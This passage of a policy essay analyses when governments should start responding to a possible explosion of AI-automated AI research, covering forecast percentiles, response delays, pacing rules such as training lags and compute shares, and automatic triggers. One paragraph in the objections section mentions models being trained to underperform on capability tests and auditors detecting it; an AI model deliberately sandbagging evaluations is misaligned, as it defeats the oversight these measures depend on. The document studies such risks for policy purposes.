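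Planning for the median can also fail in a less obvious way, because a planner who keeps updating the forecast may not start the response until the endpoint arrives. Suppose the endpoint hasn't arrived by month 9. The shortest windows are now ruled out, and the new median is almost 14 months away. The planner needs only nine months to respond, so waits another four or five, and then finds that the median is still almost 14 months away. In this example the chance that the endpoint comes within the next nine months never rises above 37%, so a planner who waits for it to reach 50% doesn't start before the endpoint comes, and the response is nine months late. This assumes that the planner learns nothing except that the endpoint hasn't arrived. Rising measurements would bring the median closer, but there may be few measurements in a fast case.

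Recent central forecasts have also been too slow. Mowshowitz points out that even METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration this year. Because this is only one year's evidence, it is a better reason to widen the forecast distribution than to shift it toward faster acceleration.

### What planning for the tail would cost

A planner who aims for the 10th percentile will be early nine times in ten, and a year early in the median case. Someone planning for the fast tail would welcome an early alarm like the plausible crossing METR found in Anthropic's low-risk July models. The same alarm looks like a false one to everyone else, and people stop responding to false alarms.

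The alarm might also never switch off. If a year passes without the endpoint, the chance that it comes within the next nine months is 37%, far above the 10% at which this planner acts. If the planner learned nothing else, the chance would stay above 10% for about 30 years. No government would keep emergency limits in place for that long based on a forecast. *Technology Speed Limits* concedes that earlier caution about AI now seems premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot about the dangers.

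*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, warns that the argument that too little caution does more harm than too much "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending". Anyone can defend one more safety measure by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. The harm from too much caution is harder to see, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Compliance costs can also favor large companies over startups, and badly designed rules can hinder the use of current AI for defense.

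Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much value customers would lose if a government planned for the fast tail. In one policy, companies spend a year on nothing but safety research and then develop AI on the original schedule, a year late. If safety research is at least 69% as productive as the scenario assumes, the chance of catastrophe is at most 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received from AI over five years, including all of the value from the first two years. Because the loss comes so early, a government that imposed this policy over a 10% chance of a short window would have trouble staying in office until events showed it was right.

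**Does the tail come from the evidence or from the model?**

Tails also depend heavily on which model of AI research the planner believes. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the recent gains are concentrated in work where a computer can check the answer, such as coding, because companies have trained their models on that kind of work. METR's measurements also rely on such tasks. He thinks better coding doesn't show that AI is gaining the other abilities it would need to drive its own improvement. He compares a closed loop of AI improving AI to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. The loop needs variety, but many copies of the same model tend to converge on the same ideas.

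He cites an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they made poor use of feedback and kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

This is good evidence that today's agents can't run a research program unaided, but weaker evidence about the next year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over that period, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Acceleration could also continue for some time with people choosing the research directions and AI doing most of the other work.

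Suppose a planner can't decide between Salvaggio's view and an explosion. On the skeptical view, the endpoint is more than three years away. On the explosive view, every window is under a year, with a median of six months. If the planner gives the explosion a 20% chance, the 10th percentile of the combined forecast is six months, but at 9% it is more than three years. A change in the planner's confidence in the explosive model is enough to cause this shift, even without new observations, and Toner and colleagues found that new data may not settle whether such a model is right.

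Critics of tail planning are right about this, but the median has the same weakness when opinion is evenly split. If the explosion has a 49% probability, the median is more than three years away, but at 51% it is less than a year away. Choosing a different percentile doesn't solve the problem, which comes from having two very different models. It is safer to check how much the plan would change if the weight on each model moved by ten percentage points.

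The fast tail may also be real for some endpoints and not for others. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that fast scenarios usually require new physical technology. It adds that great intelligence gives a large advantage only when there are many possible explanations and the evidence is noisy, but researchers then need experiments to find out which explanation is true. A cleverer experimenter can't make a week-long test finish sooner. This is a good reason to use a longer window for dangers that need laboratories or factories. The reasoning doesn't apply to stolen weights or AI-run hacking, where nearly everything happens on computers.

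### Measures that make sense either way

Some steps are worth taking whether the window is 6 months or 60. IFP proposes five criteria for finding them. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks from automated research prove unlikely
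- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse

The third criterion has the largest effect on the quantile rule, because it reduces a, the cost of being a month early. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, to have a budget of at least $84 million a year, or $7 million for each month the money is early. If being a month late would cost $693 million, the ratio of late to early costs is 99 to 1, and the planner should aim for the 1st percentile. If the center would be worth its budget anyway, a is zero and there is no reason to wait.

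IFP lists 23 measures that it thinks pass, including prototypes for checking how data centers use their chips and government guidelines for a period of very rapid progress. It doesn't argue that limits on automated research are justified now. It points out that AI could bring faster economic growth and new cures, so nobody should decide lightly to slow it down.

IFP also gives skeptics a reason to prepare. If serious harm appears and nobody has a plan, politicians will be under pressure to act quickly and may choose something crude, such as a ban on new data centers. That makes being late worse even for someone who would rather have no limits.

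Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish investments that are worthwhile on any timeline from strategies that make sense only on some. For security, they would still plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is much worse than building the means to test for it earlier than necessary. Help for displaced workers can mostly wait for measurable effects on jobs, although governments have to build the programs in advance. This follows the quantile rule, because different responses have different ratios of b to a and so should be planned for different percentiles.

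### Do tiers leave enough time?

The obvious compromise is to let the tail set the timing of cheap, reversible steps and let a later percentile set the timing of expensive ones. In the running example, suppose the preparation takes three months and the limits take the full nine:

| Step | Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Percentile | Should be in force by | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
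| Preparation: more evaluators, draft orders, practice runs | 99 times | 1st | month 2.5 | today, two weeks late |
| Limits on research at the leading companies | 2 times | 33rd | month 12 | month 3 |

Now suppose the endpoint comes in month 6. Under the compromise, the preparation is complete by month 3, but the limits don't take effect until month 12, six months too late.

Preparation could shorten the expensive step, say from nine months to four. If the planner still aims for the 33rd percentile, the limits still arrive in month 12, and the five months saved only delay the start of the process from month 3 to month 8. In the fast case, that is two months after the endpoint.

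The saved time helps in a fast case only if evidence can start the expensive step ahead of schedule. Even then, if preparation ends in month 3 and the process takes four months, the limits take effect in month 7, a month after a six-month window closes. To meet that window, the process would have to take three months and start the day preparation ended.

By then, the planner would also need to know that this was a fast case. Suppose the pace is 1.9x today, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, and grows exponentially until it reaches 5x. After three months it would be 3.1x if the window is 6 months and 2.2x if the window is 18 months. But evaluators would be measuring average progress over the three months, which is 2.4x in the first case and 2.1x in the second. With the measurement error assumed in earlier sections, a three-month average is uncertain by about 0.9x, so the evaluators would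 have almost no idea which case they were in.

So the trigger for the expensive step can't rely on the speed multiple alone. It also needs either an indicator that changes earlier, such as Davidson's test, or officials who will act on weak evidence. Officials who act on weak evidence are planning for the fast tail, whatever percentile their plan specifies.

Sarma and colleagues are wary of all automatic triggers. They observe that AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that were supposed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They say that people argue about what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee, so they would use indicators to guide regular reassessment. That is sensible with an 18-month window, but with a seven-month window, a few weeks of argument would use up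 all the time that the preparation had saved. A middle course is to start the process automatically when the reading crosses the threshold and let officials stop it, so that a delayed decision no longer means doing nothing.

Tiers do much better when the window is somewhat longer. Limits that arrive in month 12 on a fixed schedule are late in a third of cases. If preparation cuts the process to four months and a good trigger can start it as early as month 3, the limits are late only when the window is under seven months, about one case in seven. Evaluators would also have more readings before they had to decide in a 10- or 12-month window. In the half of cases where the window is longer than 18 months, companies could keep working without limits until the evidence justified them.

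## What to do when the delays are longer than the window

The subtraction sometimes gives a start date that has already passed or a threshold too low to use, like the 0.6x in the worked example.

A response can still be useful after its start date has passed. Unlike a security upgrade after a theft, a late pause still prevents whatever harm the following months would have added, so it should start at once. The planner can also try to shorten the delays, push the endpoint back, or have the warning trigger the measure directly instead of a discussion about it.

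### Shortening the delays

Wasil and colleagues gave an early account of how to do this in a 2024 paper. They trace a warning's path through the US government and find places where it could get stuck. A staffer who hears about a dangerous model may not know whom to tell. A senior official may not see why AI that is good at AI research is a security threat. Most of their remedies are cheap: regular interviews with researchers at the leading companies, a hotline staffed by people who would recognize an AI emergency, written plans with flowcharts and phone numbers, and drills.

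Under one proposal, the government would halt the dangerous system, secure its weights and convene experts within 48 hours of detecting an intelligence explosion. But the central estimate for a response under existing executive powers is three months. The proposal also assumes the government has the legal power to order a halt. In August 2026, IFP was still asking the White House to set clear roles for each agency, which Wasil and colleagues had asked for two years earlier.

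Measurement can also start before anyone suspects a crossing. Anthropic has proposed tracking how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. Evaluators who already follow such figures don't have to spend their first weeks learning how the company works, though monitoring can't remove the averaging delay. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model compresses text, can forecast a model's strength before the later stages of training. But loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds later, so evaluators who rely on it could miss an acceleration that comes from there.

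Here is what preparation might do for the nine-month process in the worked example. The shorter times are guesses.

| Stage | Unprepared | Prepared | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 4 months | 2 months | evaluators already have access and current data |
| Reporting | 2 weeks | 1 week | a named official receives the finding directly |
| Deliberation | 2.5 months | 2 weeks | officials have already agreed on the response |
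| Implementation | 2 months | 1 month | companies and agencies have practiced it |
| Total | 9 months | 3.75 months | |

If the pace doubles every three months on its way to 5x, these changes together raise the threshold from an impossible 0.6x to 2.1x. Adding the same safety margin of a third to the total delay lowers it to about 1.6x. No single change is enough, and saving two months on deliberation alone leaves the threshold just under 1x.

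### Deciding in advance

Passing a law before anyone needs it shortens the delay the most. If the law already exists and lets an agency act, the total delay falls from about 28.5 months to about 7.5, the same as under existing executive powers.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends a similar approach, in which governments avoid overregulating now but build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. This should appeal to skeptics because it commits nobody to a slowdown. But a government that had the capacity to regulate and lacked the legal authority would still have to wait for a law to pass.

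The planner also has to subtract the time that preparation takes. By the central estimate, a law that Congress starts on today would take effect in December 2028. Even then, the law may not be ready to use. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident. A law that leaves "substantial acceleration" for an agency to define could have the same problem.

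### Building verification tools early

An international agreement needs ways to check that each country is complying. IFP wants CAISI to develop these by leading a consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware for testing, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor another country's computing power without its cooperation.

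AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) says that within one country, auditors working inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough. Software that proves what a computer has run would add assurance. Between countries, the project expects to need hardware such as taps on data center networks.

Ready-made tools alone won't make an agreement fast enough. The central estimate for the whole process is 53.5 months, including 21 for implementation. If the tools cut implementation to two months, the total is still 34.5 months, which leaves no usable threshold even in the slow forecast, where the pace doubles once a year. If the countries had also done most of the negotiating beforehand, as they had before the 1963 test ban, the decision might take nine months instead of 28. The total would then be 15.5 months, which gives a threshold of about 2x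 in the slow forecast but still none if the pace doubles every six months.

### Lengthening the window

The planner can also try to delay the endpoint, which is what most pacing proposals aim to do. The AI Futures Project describes four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research whose results companies publish
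- a lag, so that companies may use a model for AI research only if its training finished at least, say, nine months earlier
- the monthly cap on each company's risk

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called in September for embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He said pacing doesn't mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer.

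At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include speed limits. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the numbers. The law would at first make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will meanwhile try a 14-day wait on its own. This is the same kind of rule as the AI Futures Project's lag, but much shorter.

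Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* provides a way to compare these rules. In its scenario, which ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually everything:

speed of progress = productivity of the AI used for research × √(computing power spent on research)

The AI's research productivity rises tenfold over the period, and total computing power doubles every six months. With no rule, the company spends half its computing power on improving its models and finishes in 18 months. A lag lowers research productivity because the company has to use an older model, and minimum shares for other uses reduce the computing power left for improving its models.

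Putting the proposals into these equations gives the following results, if each rule applies from the start:

| Rule | Final milestone delayed by | Time from halfway to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.9 months |
| 14-day wait | 3 weeks | 3.3 months |
| 90-day wait | 3.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Nine-month lag | 7.5 months | 6 months |
| Minimum shares of 70% and 25% | 15 months | 4 months |

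"Halfway" is the middle of Gan's capability scale. The minimum shares delay the endpoint most, but nearly all the extra time comes in the first half, when the models are less capable. The nine-month lag doubles the length of the second half, so a planner who expects nobody to react until the danger is obvious may prefer it. The AI Futures Project adds that a lag has a larger effect when progress is fast, so people who doubt that progress will be fast have less reason to object to one.

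The estimated 15-month delay may be too long. The project assumes that safety research would also improve capabilities, as if companies had another 5% of their computing power for capabilities work. In Gan's equations, this reduces the delay to about 10 months.

Häggström calculates that Anthropic's 14-day wait would add at most 84 days over six generations of models, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that research stops during each wait. In Gan's equations, research continues with the older model, so the table shows only three weeks. By either calculation, the wait adds far too little time for a nine-month process.

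### Does the extra time make anyone safer?

Slowing down helps only if people use the extra time well. In Gan's model, part of the danger comes from each step to a more capable AI, and part builds up each month that a dangerous AI is in use. Slowing down increases the second part. If safety research achieved nothing, minimum shares that delayed the final milestone by a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 21-month lag, which would cause the same delay, would raise it by 16.8 points.

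Amodei argues that safety research is now much more productive than it was a few years ago. He compares trying to make AI safe by studying the models of 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Gan accepts the gain in productivity as a reason for optimism but points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

That unknown determines what a government can promise. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the risk cap allows if nobody had done any safety research. Bringing it under the cap means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months even if the company does nothing else, so the work takes at least 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus a 12-month delay that a rival's progress allows. If safety research were only about half as productive as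 assumed, the work would take more than 30 months, and no rule could meet both the cap and the deadline.

A lag or a minimum share is easier for a planner to use than a risk cap, because its effect on the schedule doesn't depend on how productive safety research is, which is unknown. Under the risk cap, the delay is 12 months if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

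Gan also finds that stopping early can require fairly little sacrifice. Computing power keeps growing during the stop, so a company that waits a year can then follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety or customers. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version that meets both promises with the smallest loss to customers is a 7.5-month stop, which deprives them of about 4% of the value they would have received over five years.

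All of this assumes that companies obey the rules, that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are, and that the rival stays a fixed distance behind. The scenario also rests on judgments, so the comparison between rules is more useful than any particular number of months.

The AI Futures Project thinks pacing in the US alone could provide about a year, because China would need roughly that long to catch up if American progress stopped. IFP hopes to extend the lead through stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, among other measures. Adding a year to a six-month window would allow enough time for a nine-month process, with nine months to spare, but not for new legislation.

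However, pacing is also a response, so it has its own delays. The AI Futures Project believes the government could already impose a simple version with little preparation, though it concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress.

### Letting the warning start the measure

Many proposed thresholds trigger only an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a proposed federal framework in which CAISI must evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI can't block the release, and the company may go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, so an understaffed agency would have little effect. Even after a timely and alarming evaluation, someone would have to choose a response and carry it out, which takes 4.5 months in the worked example.

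If crossing the threshold triggered a measure automatically, the 2.5 months of deliberation would disappear. The total delay would fall from nine months to 6.5, and the threshold would rise from 1.8x to about 2.4x if the pace doubles every six months. The automatic measure can be crude as long as it is temporary. The AI Futures Project suggests a pause in which companies may use their computing power only to serve outside customers. Auditors could check this more easily than a rule that separates safety research from other research. The government could then replace the pause with a more precise measure.

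Some rules don't need a warning. Amodei's waiting period begins whenever a company finishes training a sufficiently advanced model, so nobody has to show that research has sped up. This removes most of the evaluation delay as well as the deliberation. Someone still has to judge which models are advanced enough, and companies have to follow the rule even if research never speeds up.

### Commitments that weaken as the threshold approaches

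An automatic trigger saves time only if it is still in force when the reading arrives. Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. In his November essay, Amodei explains why the company still rejects stopping. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

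Competition also limits what the company will do alone. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down without a rule requiring it. But Anthropic chose when to delay and for how long, so a planner can't schedule a response around a voluntary delay like this one.

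Revisions can also make a threshold stricter. Anthropic's change of wording in July brought its twofold threshold closer, according to METR's figures. OpenAI was rewriting its rules in August as its models approached the Critical level, and nobody outside the company could tell in advance whether the new rules would be stricter or looser. Companies do learn things that justify a revision, but their motive to revise a threshold is strongest just before it starts to restrict them.

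A planner who wants a 90% chance of being on time needs a plan that works without any commitment that has more than a 10% chance of being dropped. One safeguard would be to let any weakening of a commitment take effect only after a notice period at least as long as the total delay, so that others have time to replace the commitment.

A law that covered every company would remove the worry about domestic rivals, but governments can back out too. The AI Futures Project warns that if a government plans to wait for a milestone before acting, it may change its mind, or more dangerous milestones may pass before people agree that the first one has. It recommends trying moderate pacing now, for example by reserving 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research, because practice makes stronger measures easier to introduce later.

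### Objections to automatic triggers

Measurement error can set off an automatic trigger. With the noise assumed earlier and a check every two months, a threshold of 1.8x would give about one false alarm every three years. If each one stopped new training runs for two weeks, the lost time would be small compared with the six weeks that Anthropic gave up voluntarily. A threshold of 1.25x would give almost two false alarms a year, and companies would soon demand an exemption. At either threshold, an indefinite halt should require stronger evidence.

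Companies could also cause the opposite error by training their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by giving a model extra training on research tasks to see what it can really do.

Another worry is that whoever controls the trigger will misuse it. This is a realistic concern, since the June order against Anthropic's models came during a feud between the company and the administration. But a published number that applies to everyone leaves less room for favoritism than an official's discretion does. The AI Futures Project makes this point about limits on computing power, which affect all frontier companies equally, whereas bias in a risk assessor is hard to prove. Companies can misuse a rule as well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself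 and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow, which is a good reason not to let the leading company choose the number.

The hardest objection, raised by Sarma and colleagues, is that people should use their judgment at the time. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that choices about the pace of AI should be made through democratic processes. Legislators can make such a choice in advance, with more time to think than they would have in an emergency. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Because these institutions move so slowly, anyone who needs a decision from them should start the process early.

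Officials still need a way to stop a measure that turns out to be a mistake. If one official can cancel it quietly, companies will direct all their lobbying at that person, and the trigger will be no more reliable than a voluntary promise. It would be safer to require a public explanation and a vote, and to keep the measure in force until the vote is over.
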